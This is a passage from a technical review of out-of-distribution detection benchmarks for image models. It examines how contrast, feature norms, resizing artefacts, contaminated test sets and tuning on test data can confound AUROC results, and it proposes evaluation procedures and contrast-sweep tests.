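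The top logit also accounts for more of the energy as the logits grow, from 87% at half contrast to 98% at the original contrast and over 99.9% at double contrast. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves the general pattern for a method that rescales a classifier's internal features.

SVHN's low contrast favours score inversion in plain denoising error and density energies, but it would help the logit energy detect SVHN. The logit energy's AUROC of 0.910 could therefore come from a detector that recognises unfamiliar content or from one that partly responds to low contrast, so the absence of score inversion does not rule out contrast as a confound.

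### How much of the rule survives in real networks

Most classifiers have biases and normalisation layers, and both break the exact rule. At test time, batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, subtracts a stored average and adds a learned constant, so it acts like another bias. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, divides by the spread of the image's own features, which can remove much of a change in contrast before it reaches the logits.

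Geng and colleagues measured how far ordinary networks depart from the rule by multiplying test images by ever smaller numbers. If the logits kept their proportions, accuracy would stay the same. The results, in percent, were:

| Network | Original | × 0.25 | × 0.1 | × 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with biases | 75.4 | 66.7 | 47.3 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 without biases | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
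| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 with biases | 67.6 | 19.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 without biases | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.3 |

The ordinary networks clearly do not follow the rule, but they still respond strongly to the change. The change also darkens the images, because Geng and colleagues treat zero as black, so it is not purely a change of contrast. They report accuracy rather than energy, so their results don't show whether the energy rises or falls. An ordinary network may not give even a blank image high energy. Geng and colleagues found that several standard models assign much higher probability to particular classes when the input is all zeros, whereas a network without biases gives every class the same probability.

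More direct evidence comes from the feature norm, the length of the vector that the final layer converts into logits. Apart from the final layer's biases, doubling this vector doubles every logit, so the norm affects the energy just as contrast does in the ideal case. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), which uses the norm itself as a detector, cites reports that the norm is often lower for unfamiliar images. It also cites face-recognition studies in which the norm tracked image quality, so a low norm can mean either an unfamiliar face or a poor photograph of a familiar one.

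The feature norm also affects detectors that do not use logits. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the training features. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that this distance correlates strongly with feature norm in several networks. When they shortened the features of OOD images to about half their length, the detector accepted all the images as ID. The same change would usually raise the logit energy and make the images look more OOD. Rescaling all features to the same length made the distance less dependent on the norm and improved detection.

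A large norm can cause errors too. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) notes that a density model fitted to features may flag a perfect picture of a cat as out-of-distribution because its feature norm is unusually high. These studies show that feature norm can affect a score separately from an image's content, but not how much of the variation in norm comes from contrast.

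### The spread across networks

Recent results for the logit energy depend heavily on the classifier. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested 11 publicly available ImageNet classifiers on the same five OOD sets. The table shows average AUROCs for six of the classifiers and for all 11 together.

| Classifier | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.894 | 0.904 |
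| ResNet-50 V1 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.806 | 0.720 |
| Swin-B | 0.793 | 0.641 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.803 | 0.574 |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 0.775 | 0.525 |
| **Average of all 11** | **0.820** | **0.758** |

Energy beats softmax confidence on five of the 11 ImageNet classifiers, but by at most 0.025, and it trails by as much as 0.25 on the others. On six CIFAR-100 architectures, energy averages 0.775 and softmax confidence averages 0.760. The advantage that Liu and colleagues reported on small images has therefore not carried over reliably to ImageNet.

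The two ResNet-50 models differ only in how they were trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) studied the effect of training with 56 ResNet-50 models and 21 detectors. The match between model and detector explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, more than the choice of either alone. Modern training recipes, including those that blend training images or paste parts of one into another, narrowed the range of the largest logits and made ID and OOD images overlap more. This may explain the poor result for ResNet-50 V2, because the largest logit makes up most of the energy.

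### Classifiers trained on a single domain

A classifier can also become insensitive to a complete change in an image's subject. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training on a single domain, where all classes share a visual context, such as tissue slides from one kind of microscope. Properties common to all slides do not help the classifier tell the classes apart, so training does not reward representing them.

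Suppose we train a linear classifier on images that differ along one direction, which separates the classes, while a second direction carries no information about the class. Training usually penalises large weights, so the best weight for the second direction is zero. A new image that differs from a training image only in that second direction has the same logits, and therefore the same energy.

In deep networks, the loss of information is only approximate. Yang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the energies of ID and OOD images can differ. The bound is small if the two groups have similar features in the directions that separate the classes and the final layer is nearly insensitive to all other directions. In six of their eight single-domain datasets, the effective number of feature directions was close to the number of classes, out of a possible 2,048.

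They then tested ResNet-50 classifiers on images from other domains and on new classes from the same domain. The average AUROCs over the eight datasets were:

| Score | Other domains | New classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.817 | 0.729 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.912 | 0.724 |
| Mahalanobis, DINOv2 features | 0.996 | 0.623 |

The score in the last row uses features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, without further training. It detects a change of domain almost perfectly but is the worst of the three at detecting new classes. When each score's threshold is set to catch 95% of images from other domains, the energy score wrongly flags 53% of ID images, while the DINOv2 score wrongly flags 1%.

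The features keep some information about the domain. The Mahalanobis score uses the same ResNet-50 features as the energy and is much better at detecting images from other domains. In most of the tests, the features of OOD images also had larger components than those of ID images in directions that do not separate the classes. The final layer largely ignores these directions, which affects the energy more than a distance measured on the features. Yang and colleagues also trained the networks to predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. This raised the energy's AUROC to 0.854 on other domains and 0.770 on new classes.

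A classifier of apple-leaf diseases shows how large the failure can be. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, reports these AUROCs for its energy, before and after fine-tuning on 1,600 auxiliary OOD photographs:

| OOD set | Energy | Energy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.516 | 0.938 |
| Textures | 0.777 | 0.942 |
| Flowers | 0.404 | 0.952 |

Before fine-tuning, the energy score barely separated cars from apple leaves and was inverted on flowers. This fits the single-domain explanation, but Shah did not measure how many feature directions the network used. Fine-tuning lowered classification accuracy by about one percentage point. It worked on three datasets but may not work on others, since Lee and Kang found that detectors fitted to OOD data often learn to recognise particular datasets.

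### Do learned features escape pixel statistics?

Defenders of classifier-based scores can argue that contrast is a problem only for models of pixels. A classifier learns features that distinguish a horse from a truck in bright or dull light, so its energy score should depend on what the image shows.

The best evidence for this is the comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which have similar low-level statistics. Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.87 for the energy on this pair, while plain denoising error reaches only 0.601. CIFAR-100 has slightly higher pooled variance, so if that reflects higher contrast, the scaling rule would lower the energy's AUROC. Class labels evidently give the classifier information that the denoiser lacks.

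Lee and Kang's results also show that the energy is more than a fixed image statistic. All 11 classifiers scored the same images, so a fixed statistic would have had the same AUROC with all of them. On textures, the energy's AUROC was 0.867 with ResNet-50 V1 and 0.486 with V2. But the energy could still depend on image contrast as well as training, and training may change how strongly it responds to contrast.

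The earlier experiment with untrained networks is evidence against the objection. In that experiment, common classifier-based detectors flagged blurred photographs and accepted noisy ones. The scaling rule predicts this pattern, because blurring lowers an image's variance and noise raises it. Training could weaken the response, but Geng and colleagues measured accuracy losses that show trained networks remain sensitive to the scale of their input.

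An energy score could be insensitive to pixel statistics and still be a poor detector. The apple-leaf classifier's energy hardly distinguishes leaves from cars, despite the obvious differences in colour, texture and shape. A classifier that discards such differences may avoid confounding by pixel statistics on one benchmark but miss a real change of domain in use.

None of these studies reports how a trained classifier's energy score changes when only the contrast of an image changes. The size of the effect is therefore unknown for the networks in the benchmarks, and it probably differs between architectures because they normalise their features differently.

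## Choosing in-distribution and out-of-distribution test images

The choice of test images can make the same score look like a good detector, a useless one or an inverted one. For example, using an image's variance as the score could give an AUROC anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how the in-distribution and out-of-distribution test images differ in contrast.

Every score that reduces an image to one number has blind spots of this kind. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves this by taking images that share a score but differ in content, and making some of them more common at the expense of others. The new distribution of images has exactly the same distribution of scores, so the AUROC is 0.5. The same paper compared several classifier-based scores, including the logit energy, with CIFAR-10 as ID. The scores ranked the OOD sets in much the same order, with flipped CIFAR-10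 images closest to normal and butterflies and MNIST digits furthest away. The average over a benchmark therefore depends heavily on its mix of easy and hard datasets.

### What published pixel statistics show

The variances in the table are published standard deviations, squared and then averaged over the colour channels. The pooled figures, except the one for ImageNet, come from the comment under the script by weiaicunzai.

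| Dataset | Mean | Pooled variance | Average within-image variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.473 | 0.0629 | at least 0.0404 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.478 | 0.0712 | at least 0.0402 |
| SVHN | 0.451 | 0.0395 | at most 0.0395 |
| MNIST | 0.131 | 0.0949 | at most 0.0949 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.286 | 0.1246 | at most 0.1246 |
| ImageNet | 0.449 | 0.0511, type unclear | unknown |

The upper limits hold because pooled variance also includes differences in brightness between images. The lower limits for the CIFAR sets are the squares of the smaller standard deviations in use, which appear to be averages of the standard deviations within each image.

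These limits are just enough to show that SVHN has less contrast than CIFAR-10 on average. The real difference is probably larger, because SVHN's pooled variance also includes differences in brightness between house numbers photographed in different light. CIFAR-100 has a higher pooled variance than CIFAR-10 but almost the same lower limit, so the two may differ more in how much brightness varies between images than in contrast. MNIST differs greatly from all the photographic datasets because its images are mostly black.

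The ImageNet figure is less useful. *Understanding Image Normalization in CNNs* (2024) lists the usual standard deviations as 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, but pmeier (2020), in *Document origin of preprocessing mean / std*, notes that their origin is only partially known. These values would put ImageNet below CIFAR-10 in pooled variance, whereas Nalisnick and colleagues measured the highest variance in ImageNet and the lowest in SVHN.

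None of these figures measures smoothness. Tack and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, used a simple measure called total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}}(x_i-x_j)^2 .$$

Their score is the distance between an image's total variation and the average over the training images. With CIFAR-10 as ID, it reaches an AUROC of 0.859 on SVHN and 0.521 on CIFAR-100, so SVHN's total variation differs strongly from CIFAR-10's, while CIFAR-100's hardly differs. The score also outperforms LMD on SVHN, where LMD reaches 0.821. Total variation depends on contrast as well as smoothness, since doubling an image's contrast quadruples it.

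### Running each pair in both directions

A score that always rises with image variance, or always falls with it, does well when one dataset is in-distribution and the other is out-of-distribution, but fails when the two are swapped. Plain denoising error behaves this way on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Testing every pair in both directions also makes average AUROCs easier to interpret. If both directions use the same test images, a fixed image statistic's two AUROCs for each pair add up to 1, so its average over the benchmark is exactly 0.5. The twelve pairs that Javid and colleagues used have this structure, so a fixed statistic cannot explain DDPM-OOD's average of 0.817. On a benchmark that uses CIFAR-10 only as the ID set, a fixed statistic can average above 0.5.

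A score can separate two image sets perfectly, whichever set is ID, and still measure only contrast. Suppose the images in set A have variances between 0.02 and 0.04, with an average of 0.03, and those in set B have variances between 0.05 and 0.07, with an average of 0.06. The score is the distance between an image's variance and the ID average. Whichever set is ID, its images lie within 0.01 of that average and the OOD images lie at least 0.02 away. The AUROC is therefore 1 in both cases, although the detector has learned only the average variance of its training data. Ruling this out requires matching the variances of the images in the two sets.

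A difference in AUROC when CIFAR-10 and SVHN swap roles does not prove that image variance is responsible. CIFAR-10 contains many kinds of objects and backgrounds, including plain surfaces, while SVHN contains only house numbers. A model trained on CIFAR-10 may therefore generalize better to SVHN than the reverse, which would lower the AUROC when CIFAR-10 is in-distribution, regardless of contrast. Classifier-based scores also depend on the number of classes and the classifier's accuracy.

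*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) also describes a distribution mismatch in SVHN. A mismatch between the training and test images would be consistent with the conflicting variance figures published for SVHN. A model trained on SVHN would then score even the ID test images as somewhat unusual, which affects only comparisons that use SVHN as the ID dataset.

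*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) used each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, and found that no method was best on every pair.

### Resizing artefacts

Many older results use small versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, which contains photographs of ten kinds of scene. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made two versions of each dataset, one by cutting out random 32-by-32-pixel patches and one by shrinking whole images to that size. A patch of a large photograph often shows part of a smooth surface, while a shrunken photograph fits a whole scene into the same number of pixels. The same pictures can therefore produce two OOD sets with quite different amounts of fine detail.

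Shrinking an image can also add detail that was not in the scene. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest, which turns fine texture into false, jagged patterns called aliasing. Averaging the pixels in each block instead largely prevents this. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) describes resizing artefacts as a key source of overly optimistic results.

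Tack and colleagues found such artefacts in the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet sets and made new versions by resizing the images correctly. They then compared their smoothness score with trained detectors. The table includes the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier, a network trained to recognise how far an image has been rotated, and their own method CSI, which learns to tell images and their rotated copies apart. CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution set throughout.

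| OOD set | Smoothness | Rotation | CSI | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, old | 0.957 | 0.892 | 0.975 | 0.907 |
| LSUN, new | 0.441 | 0.777 | 0.903 | 0.875 |
| ImageNet, old | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.976 | 0.883 |
| ImageNet, new | 0.528 | 0.832 | 0.933 | 0.874 |

On the old LSUN images, the smoothness score beats the rotation network and the classifier. On the new ones, the smoothness score falls slightly below chance, and the trained detectors drop by 0.03 to 0.12. The artefacts also affect which method looks better. The rotation network beats softmax confidence on the old ImageNet images but loses to it on the new ones.

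The LSUN comparison is cleaner than the ImageNet one because both LSUN versions show the same ten kinds of scene. Tack and colleagues drew the new ImageNet images from a different selection of classes, so part of the change there may come from image content.

### Familiar objects in OOD sets

An OOD test set can also contain objects from the ID classes. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of twelve sets that researchers use as OOD for ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as ID if any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes appeared in it, even in the background. Some ID images came from overlapping categories, such as "hayfield" in the scene collection Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others contained an ID object by accident, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra among the striped textures.

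These errors limit the AUROC that a detector of new classes can reach. Let $p$ be the share of OOD images that contain ID objects. A perfect detector of new classes ranks the remaining images above every ID image. If it scores the contaminated ones like ordinary ID images, they win half of their comparisons, so

$$\text{AUROC}=(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot\tfrac12=1-\tfrac p2 .$$

| OOD set | Images with ID objects | Resulting limit on AUROC |
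|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% | 0.99 |

In the other five sets, between 20.0% and 53.4% of the images are in-distribution. A detector that scores well above the limit must be using something other than the absence of known classes, such as the style or composition of the photographs.

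Contamination penalises better classifiers. In one example, a strong vision transformer recognised oranges behind a flying fox and accepted the picture, which counted as an error. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, rejected the picture and was scored as correct. On Species, removing the contaminated images lowered the false positive rate by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis detector and by 25.6% for softmax confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 new classes, and checked every image by hand.

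Bitterwolf and colleagues also test detectors on 17 sets of simple synthetic images that any good detector should reject, such as plain black, white or grey pictures and smooth noise. A detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. They report passes and failures separately because an average over many datasets could hide a complete failure on black images, which a broken or covered camera can produce.

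Many detectors fail on single-colour images. With a ConvNeXt classifier trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image as in-distribution, while softmax confidence accepted none. With a ConvNeXt pretrained on more data, the Mahalanobis detector accepted only 2.8% of single-colour images, but still accepted all the black, white and grey ones.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested classifiers, but plain images test reconstruction error and density energies even more directly, because a score that rises with contrast tends to accept them as in-distribution. Noise images can test intermediate cases. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) uses random noise averaged over blocks of increasing size. The averaging lowers contrast along with complexity, as in the similar test by Elflein and colleagues.

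### Holding out whole datasets

Some detectors use OOD images to set a constant or to combine several measurements into one score. The usual safeguard is to test on other images from the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang argue that this does not prevent a detector from learning to recognise that dataset, and measured how much it matters with 11 ImageNet classifiers and six CIFAR-100 architectures:

1. Split the ID test images and every OOD dataset into two halves.
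2. Under the usual protocol, fit the detector on one half of the ID images and one half of the target OOD dataset.
3. Under the hold-out protocol, fit it on the same ID images and on halves of all the other OOD datasets.
4. Test both versions on the remaining half of the ID images and of the target dataset.
5. Repeat for every OOD dataset and average.

Because the test images are identical, the difference in AUROC shows how much earlier exposure to the target dataset helped the detector. Lee and Kang call this difference "inflation".

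| Detector | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fit to OOD data | 0.8913 | 0.8913 | 0.8084 | 0.8084 |
| One constant, set on a designated dataset | 0.8940 | 0.8941 | 0.8074 | 0.8073 |
| One constant, set on the target dataset | 0.8991 | 0.8939 | 0.8228 | 0.8075 |
| Linear fit to 13 measurements | 0.9209 | 0.9015 | 0.8523 | 0.8042 |
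| Linear fit to all features | 0.9891 | 0.9165 | 0.9451 | 0.7470 |
| Small neural network on all features | 0.9908 | 0.9141 | 0.9421 | 0.7454 |

The detector in the top row compares an image's distance to the nearest class average with the spread of its distances to all class averages. On ImageNet, the linear fit to all features scores 0.098 higher than this detector under the usual protocol, but only 0.025 higher on unseen datasets. On CIFAR-100, it scores 0.137 higher under the usual protocol and 0.061 lower on unseen datasets. The effect is larger at a fixed threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. At that threshold, the linear fit accepts 5% of ImageNet's OOD images under the usual protocol and 35% when the dataset is new. On CIFAR-100, it accepts 26% and 80%.

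The contamination figures support this explanation. If the limit $1-p/2$ applies to the five ImageNet OOD sets in this experiment and NINCO has no contamination, a perfect detector of new classes would average about 0.93. The reported 0.989 is higher, so the linear fit evidently separates many pictures with familiar objects by their source.

Geometry explains the inflation. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement of dataset $t$'s average features from the ID average, in units of the features' spread. A linear fit to dataset $t$ points along $\Delta_t$, while a fit to the other datasets points along their average displacement. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between these directions, the loss is

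$$d'_{\text{usual}}-d'_{\text{held out}}=\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t).$$

Here $d'$ is the AUROC converted into a distance between two bell curves. With a displacement of 2 and an angle of 60 degrees, $d'$ falls from 2 to 1 and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76. At 90 degrees, the held-out AUROC would be 0.5. Across 274 combinations of classifier and input, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.97.

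The inflation depends more on what the detector can measure than on its number of parameters. Lee and Kang gave a linear fit the distances from an image to all class averages, either in class order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the distances but removes the information about which class each belongs to, so the fit cannot use the fact that one OOD dataset lies near a particular class. Sorting cut the inflation from 0.083 to 0.031 on ImageNet and from 0.168 to 0.068 on CIFAR-100. Raising the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 with the same 13 inputs increased the inflation by only 0.016.

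Setting one constant on a designated validation dataset did not inflate results on either benchmark. This is good evidence that modest tuning is safe, although the designated datasets, OpenImage-O and TinyImageNet, are also among the test sets. Tuning on every test set is riskier. For example, *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019) set aside 1,000 labelled images for each pair of ID and OOD datasets to choose parameters and decide when to stop training.

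The hold-out protocol cannot detect a confound that all the OOD datasets share. If they were all smoother than the ID images, a detector fitted to smoothness would also work on the held-out dataset. Lee and Kang's experiment also covers only classifier features. Reconstruction scores have their own settings to tune, such as the noise level and the distance measure, and nobody has run a similar experiment to measure how much tuning them inflates the results.

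### Reporting the best result seen during training

A detector's AUROC changes as its network trains, so reporting the highest value means using the OOD test images to choose the network. If the AUROC fluctuates around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 50 independent checkpoints (saved versions of the network) would average about 0.97. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar in practice, so picking the best usually raises the AUROC by less, but energy-based models can vary widely between runs.

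*Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* trains an energy-based model together with an autoencoder on MNIST, in 13 runs, and tracks OOD detection throughout training. Its main OOD results are the best scores reached during training, with AUROCs from 0.968 to 0.984 in three cases. It does not name the OOD images, so readers cannot check how they differ from MNIST in contrast or smoothness.

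The paper also compares four rules for choosing a checkpoint, including taking the last checkpoint and taking the one with the largest energy gap between training images and generated samples. These rules need no OOD images, so the AUROC at a checkpoint chosen by any of them would be a fairer estimate, but the paper does not report it. The checkpoints that detected OOD images best did not always generate the best digits, so choosing a checkpoint by image quality could give a weaker detector.

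Checkpoint selection matters particularly for a score that depends on contrast. If the score rises with contrast at some points in training and falls with it at others, the best checkpoint is the one where that direction happens to separate the OOD set from the in-distribution images.

### A procedure

1. Prepare all datasets from their original images with the same resizing method, one that averages pixels before discarding any. Compute the mean, variance and total variation of each image at the resolution the model receives.
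2. Include a pair with similar statistics, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a pair with very different ones, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Add an OOD set with more contrast or fine detail than the ID set, because a benchmark with only smooth OOD sets rewards any score that flags smoothness.
3. Train a model on each dataset of a pair and report the AUROC in both directions, next to the AUROCs of variance and total variation alone.
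4. Inspect a random sample of every OOD set for ID objects. With 400 images, an estimate near 50% is accurate to about five percentage points. For ImageNet, NINCO avoids most of this work.
5. Add plain black, white and grey images and noise of varying smoothness, and report passes and failures separately from the average.
6. If the method needs OOD data for tuning, divide the OOD data by dataset, not by image. Keep related sets, such as cropped and resized LSUN, on the same side of the split.
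7. Before scoring the final OOD sets, fix the noise levels, the distance measure, the number of training runs and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Fix the direction of the score too, since reversing it afterwards would turn an AUROC of 0.148 into 0.852. Then score the final sets once and report every run.

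## Testing whether a score measures anything beyond variance

Well-chosen test images make an AUROC easier to interpret, but they do not show which properties of an image affect the score. Finding those properties takes a sequence of tests, ranging from ones that need no trained model to ones that need edited copies of every test image. Starting with the simplest tests can save work, because a simple baseline sometimes answers the question before any images need editing.

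### Simple statistics as detectors

The evaluator starts by scoring the same test images with their variance, their power spectrum and their compressed size, and computes an AUROC for each. Variance and PNG file size are already single numbers, but the spectrum has to be reduced to one. A good choice is the error of the best linear denoiser at the same noise level if the score being tested is reconstruction error, or the Gaussian energy if it is a density energy.

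Suppose variance alone reaches an AUROC of 0.95 and the model's score reaches 0.94. The benchmark gives no reason to train a model, but the score may still measure something other than variance, since two detectors with the same AUROC can flag different images. A score that beats every baseline can also still depend on the same simple image statistics, for example by combining contrast with smoothness.

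Research on brain scans shows the value of comparing detectors with a simple baseline. The detectors train only on healthy brains and must then mark the pixels that belong to a lesion. Most reconstruct the scan and flag the pixels with large errors. In *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021) compared several learned detectors with a rule that flags the brightest pixels in FLAIR scans, a type of MRI in which fluid is dark and many lesions are bright. The brightness rule had a higher Dice score on several common datasets of tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the flagged and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes.

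*MedIAnomaly* (2024) repeated the comparison on another set of tumour scans, BraTS2021. Thresholding brightness had the second-best Dice score of all the methods, ahead of those based on diffusion models. The paper recommends the threshold as a standard baseline wherever anomalies differ strongly in brightness. Interpreting favourable results for denoising requires the same baseline. For example, the denoiser in *Denoising Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (2022) detected tumours better than other unsupervised methods at the time, but the lesions were brighter than the surrounding tissue.

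More recently, *MIRTO* (2026) found the opposite when it tested three reconstruction models on T2 scans, in which healthy fluid is also bright. At equally permissive thresholds, the models beat T2 brightness by 0.28 to 0.46 in Dice, so they measure something beyond the brightness of their own input. They also beat FLAIR brightness in Dice, although FLAIR brightness ranked pixels better by some other measures.

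The two baselines in *MIRTO* serve different purposes. One is FLAIR brightness, which cannot explain the models' scores because the models never received the FLAIR scans. If this baseline outperformed a model, a hospital with FLAIR scans might not need the model. A baseline can test for a confound only if it uses the same image as the model.

### Correlation among in-distribution images

If a simple statistic separates the test sets, the next step is to check whether the score correlates with it. This check should use only ID images, because in a mixture of ID and OOD images, any two quantities that differ between the sets are correlated, even if neither affects the other.

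There is good reason to expect scores to correlate with image variance. *ARES* (2022) points out that using squared error as an anomaly score assumes the errors of all normal images come from one distribution, although some kinds of normal image are probably harder to reconstruct than others. Perceptual distances also need to be checked for this correlation. According to *DDoS* (2024), the LPIPS distance between an OOD image and its restoration can be low because their local textures are similar.

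A rank correlation is the natural measure, because the AUROC depends only on order. A simple model converts it into an AUROC. Suppose the score and the log of the variance follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$ among ID images. In the OOD set, the log-variance is higher by $d$ standard deviations, and the score follows it by the same rule as before. The score then shifts by $\rho d$ standard deviations, and

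$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Shift in log-variance, $d$ | Variance alone | Score, $\rho=0.3$ | Score, $\rho=0.6$ | Score, $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.584 | 0.664 | 0.738 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.664 | 0.802 | 0.898 |

If mean image variance differs by two standard deviations between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets, a moderate correlation of 0.6 between score and variance is enough for an AUROC of 0.80, even if the score does not respond to content. If the measured AUROC is much higher than the value predicted from this shift and correlation, variance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

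A correlation between the score and variance does not show that variance causes the score to change, because high-contrast photographs also tend to have more texture and larger files, and either could be the cause. A correlation near zero does not rule out a dependence on variance either, because a score that rises at both unusually low and unusually high variance can be uncorrelated with it. The evaluator should therefore also plot the score against variance.

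### Changing only the contrast

To test for a causal effect, the evaluator changes the contrast of an image and scores it again. For an image with mean $m$, replace every pixel $x$ with

$$x_c=m+c\,(x-m).$$

Multiplying each pixel's deviation from the image's mean by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$ and leaves the brightness, the objects and the proportions of coarse and fine detail unchanged. Repeating this for values of $c$ from 0.5 to 1.5 gives a curve of score against contrast for each image. With a linear denoiser and a uniform mean training image, reconstruction error plotted against $c^2$ is a straight line. If a trained network's curve bends on this plot, the bend shows where the Gaussian account stops holding.

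Values of $c$ above 1 push some pixels below black or above white, and clipping them changes the image in other ways, so the experiment should exclude images with many clipped pixels. For reconstruction error, it should also use the same draws of noise for every version of an image, because random differences may otherwise hide a small effect.

A washed-out photograph may itself be OOD, so a change in score is not necessarily a fault. The direction of the change helps to show whether it is. A detector of unusual contrast should give a higher score when contrast is well above or well below normal. If the score keeps falling as contrast falls, washed-out images are scored as more normal than the originals. Nalisnick and colleagues observed this with likelihoods when they greyed images. A logit energy may have the opposite fault and score images with exaggerated contrast as especially normal.

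To measure the size of the variance effect on a benchmark, one can rescale each ID image to the variance of a randomly chosen OOD image and test the rescaled images against the originals. Both sets show ID content, so the AUROC measures what the difference in contrast can produce by itself. If SVHN gives an AUROC of 0.15 and the rescaled CIFAR-10 images give 0.20, contrast alone would be enough to cause most of the inversion. If the rescaled images give 0.45, smoothness or something else must cause most of it.

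The contrast sweep cannot fully separate variance from complexity, because lowering contrast usually makes the file smaller too. Storing pixels as decimal numbers avoids losing detail to rounding, but a model that responds to complexity may still respond to the smaller differences between pixels.

An evaluator can also vary the anomaly and leave the rest of the image alone. In *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) varied the brightness and texture of anomalies in medical images and compared their effect on the error with that of imperfect reconstruction elsewhere in the image. They conclude that ordinary reconstruction errors can easily overshadow the anomaly.

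An anomaly that covers 1% of an image and differs from its reconstruction by 0.2 adds 0.0004 to the mean squared error. If the typical error elsewhere is 0.05, the rest of the image contributes about 0.0025. A healthy image whose mean squared error is 16% above 0.0025 therefore gets about the same score as the image with the anomaly. Differences in contrast or texture can easily cause a gap of that size.

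### Recoloured artefacts as a model experiment

Anthony and colleagues' study of skin-lesion photographs is a good model for this kind of experiment, although it tests colour rather than variance. They labelled 11,355 images by the colour of an artefact, a chart in the photograph, and tested 40 detectors in 3,795 configurations. They recoloured the charts by shifting each colour channel by a constant, which changes a chart's average colour but keeps the variance and texture within it. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion.

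On the original photographs, including those with ink marks, 17 detectors based on a classifier's internal features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the artefact did not have a lesion-like colour. The 13 detectors based mainly on the classifier's outputs lost 1.5 points. Two denoising detectors, DDPM-OOD with squared error and with LPIPS, gained 0.6 and 2.3 points.

The recoloured charts allow a stricter comparison, because the same photographs appear in two colours:

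| Detector | Lesion-like charts | The same charts in black | Other charts | The same charts in lesion colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based, average of 17 | 0.822 | 0.768 | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.967 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.961 |
| Residual (feature-based) | 0.931 | 0.672 | 0.926 | 0.699 |
| One denoising detector | 0.877 | 0.854 | 0.864 | 0.879 |
| The other denoising detector | 0.744 | 0.750 | 0.769 | 0.751 |

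Turning charts black lowered the AUROC of 16 of the 17 feature-based detectors, which is good evidence that colour itself affects them. The denoising detectors' AUROCs changed by at most 0.022, in inconsistent directions, and their 95% confidence intervals are at least that wide. Colour similarity may affect the denoisers less because a denoiser has to restore the whole image, while the classifier learned to recognise lesions.

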